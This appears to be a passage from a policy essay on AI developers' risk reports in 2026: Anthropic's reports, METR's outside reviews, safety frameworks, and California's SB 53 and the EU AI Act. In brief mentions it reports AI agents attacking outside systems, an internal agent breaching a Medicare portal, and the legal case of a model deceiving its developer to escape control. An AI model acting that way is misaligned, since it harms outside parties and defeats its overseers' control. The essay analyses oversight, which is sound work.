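The August report also corrected an assumption in the February one. In February, Anthropic listed its classifiers, filters meant to block help with biological weapons, among the protections behind its "very low but not negligible" rating for the production of known chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers had not been running on contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers,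 Anthropic raised its rating for the earlier period after learning of the gap.

Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous customers, so the extra risk may have been small. The error is still instructive because finding it required only a check that a filter was switched on, not a theory of misalignment. For eleven months, either nobody checked or nobody noticed the result.

### What METR could see and say

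METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk documents since 2025, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) broadly agreed that the risk was low. The terms of its reviews have varied considerably since then.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: evaluation of Mythos 5.1 before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
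| 20 October: misalignment section of the August report | The internal version of the report only | Could veto publication or redact any part; did neither |
| 5 November: automated R&D section, with a separate study of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and did; METR could disclose this |

Anthropic did not pay for the September evaluation, according to METR (2026). An unpaid reviewer has less reason to please the company but still depends on it for future access.

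Ten days is also a short time to examine a model that can do most of what testers ask. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded, partly from additional evidence that Anthropic shared, that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. An outside evaluator whose tests cannot find a model's limits has to rely more on what the developer tells it.

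METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider outside review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. Any of the companies could withdraw. METR found this kind of periodic, company-wide assessment more promising than examining one model at release, and the pattern of the 2026 incidents is consistent with that conclusion.

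### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR's most specific criticism of a risk report concerned the February one, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low, citing an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

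On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because, since the model's release, the model had fallen short in METR's own tests and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a whole field of research. So the conclusion was probably right, but the best evidence for it did not exist when Anthropic made its decision.

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict on misalignment. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low in July, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's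 methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited capability stops being valid as models improve. If the rating depended mainly on safeguards, Anthropic could reasonably hope that it would also apply to the next model.

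Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked without internal data, call their review relatively lightweight. They expect future reviews to have different terms because Anthropic has since announced a new policy on independent evaluators.

### The early-warning threshold

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Its purpose is to identify the acceleration before models improve too quickly for safeguards to keep up. The threshold is reached when progress is roughly twice as fast as it was before AI assistance. Anthropic judged that its July models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold.

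METR's study of Anthropic's research shows why this is hard to settle. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If AI caused 60% of it, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times the earlier rate, which is less than double. But researchers were already getting some help from AI in the earlier period, so the increase over unassisted research would be larger. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the study and thought the threshold had been crossed.

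Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too highly for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Anthropic also revised this threshold, and the one for novel chemical and biological weapons, between its two reports. Mowshowitz complains that thresholds get redefined when a model crosses them. A developer can have good reasons to replace a badly worded threshold, but an outside body would be better placed to judge them.

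Readers cannot resolve the disagreement themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic said the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable safety argument, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help competitors do it. But the redactions also serve the company's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell which consideration decided a particular redaction.

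The earlier reviews led to changes in the documents. After METR criticised an assessment of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent METR a revised version within about three weeks, and METR (2026) reviewed both versions. Anthropic also planned to revise the February section on automated R&D. There was no such dispute over METR's October review. Anthropic suggested changes to the wording and one part of the method, and METR kept all its conclusions.

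Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviews of this kind are premature. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, scientists with no stake in faster progress could join the debate, and readers could judge whether the investigators were competent.

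Her example is METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, in which METR described its methods in detail but withheld the prompts and code. It is easier to be open about a past incident than about research that a competitor could copy. The November study suggests that there will be the least transparency on the questions where evidence is most valuable.

### Older criticism of safety frameworks

Risk reports developed from safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compare the task to crossing a minefield. They say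 a framework should avoid the mines people can detect, improve the detectors, and allow for the mines nobody can detect yet. They found that most frameworks attempted the first and almost none attempted the last.

Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed substantial risk. It also recognised that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that ignorance about a danger is no reason to think it is small. The 1986 NEPA rule handled such gaps better by requiring agencies to state what information was missing and why it mattered.

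They also objected that Anthropic had deleted a promise to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause training. None of the five companies stated how much risk it would accept or had a process for estimating the total risk. Collman and colleagues want numerical estimates, even if they are guesses, because others could then criticise the estimates.

Numerical estimates can make guesses look more reliable than they are, as they did for the Kansas laboratory. But those numbers also let reviewers find the weak assumptions behind them. If the department had written "low" both times, reviewers would have had much less to dispute.

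Some of this criticism is now out of date. In its August report, Anthropic covers internal models, makes an explicit claim about unlisted threats and admits that its tests may miss things, though it still expresses its conclusions in words rather than numbers. Frameworks across the industry are also commonly vague about consequences. They often say only that the company "may consider" pausing, and leave unclear who would decide.

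Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, once a model reached a critical capability level, staff had to write a safety case, and a corporate body had to judge it adequate before general release. Requiring this approval is an advantage over Anthropic's periodic reports. But no review was required if tests failed to detect that a model had reached the level, and the review only had to happen before general release, which comes late in a model's life. DeepMind has since extended such reviews to some large internal deployments.

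### Whether an assessment has ever stopped a release

There seems to be no public case of a developer's risk report, or an outside review of one, stopping a release, though in several cases they had weaker effects.

The best-documented effect of assessment before release is that developers add safeguards. In 2025, for example, several companies strengthened protections against biological misuse because tests were inconclusive. Like conditions attached to planning permission, these safeguards help only if someone checks them, as the classifier gap at Anthropic illustrates.

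Companies have also limited access to their models. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation and is keeping Model 2 in-house. But it rated the risks from both as low, so the ratings alone don't explain these restrictions. Cost, competition or worries about hacking could explain them instead.

Developers have also delayed releases. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months because it feared misuse, while releasing smaller versions in stages. GPT-2 was weak by later standards and OpenAI had few commercial customers, so this case doesn't show what a company would do now with a product worth billions.

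The most significant change of course in 2026 followed incidents. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after their agents had attacked outside systems. In its February report, Anthropic had concluded that its development and deployment to date passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because they kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. Any developer that believes it does good could make the same argument, and it is hard to see what, short of an alarming finding, would change the result.

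As with planning decisions, a lack of cancelled releases doesn't show whether reviews influence developers. Outsiders can't tell whether a team fixed or abandoned a model because it expected a bad review, since developers publish their reasons for releasing a model but rarely their reasons for abandoning one.

### What California and the EU require

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed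 it, but Meta refused.

| | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The developer, which must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | The developer, normally with independent outside evaluators as well |
| When | By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model | Throughout the model's life, with a report to regulators by the time it goes on the market |
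| Internal deployment | Covered; the developer sends the state a summary of its assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses | Covered for models on their way to market; a model that never leaves the company probably falls outside |
| Who checks | The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports; the attorney general can sue | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model |
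| Who can refuse | Nobody outside the company | Nobody beforehand; the Commission can later restrict or withdraw the model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Unlike planning permission, neither regime makes a developer wait for outside consent before going ahead. Under SB 53, a developer could publish an assessment that finds a serious risk and release the model the same day. Anthropic's own senior executives, its board and a trust that appoints some of its directors hold the veto over the company's major advances.

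SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This makes their safety promises more binding than the "where feasible" safeguards in many environmental statements. But it also rewards vague promises, because a promise to consider pausing is much harder to break than a promise to pause at a definite threshold. The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large.

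*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's law as a way to produce evidence while AI is changing too quickly for detailed rules. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices, and government bodies can then check what they claim. But the report concludes that California still needs more people who can check these claims, and better information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

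The definitions in SB 53 illustrate the second problem. As passed, the law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal injured nobody, so the company could have argued that it had nothing to report to California, even though other developers would want to know about such a near miss.

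SB 53 also defines catastrophe more broadly than Anthropic does. The law covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, if a model contributes to it in certain ways. Anthropic's February report uses "catastrophic" for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves the statutory definition to separate documents. An attack that killed 200 people would count under SB 53 but might not in the report, so a "low" risk rating in the report does not establish that the risk is low under the law's definition.

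The EU rules give regulators more information and more specific duties to enforce. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The inclusion of manipulation fills the gap that Collman and colleagues had noticed. Signatories must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. The AI Office gets a full report that the public may never see, which partly avoids the conflict between openness and commercial secrecy that limited METR's November study. The office's powers to enforce these duties were due to begin only in August 2026, so there is little experience of how it will use them.

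The main weakness of the EU's rules is that they are tied to the market. Model 2 was more capable overall than anything Anthropic sold, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal. California's law covers such models, at least through the summaries, but California cannot order a company to stop using them. The EU can withdraw a model from sale, but the company can still use it internally.

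UK AISI tests models by agreement with their developers, which is why Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 after pausing some outside tests. A House of Commons committee made recommendations in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), but the government is free to reject them.
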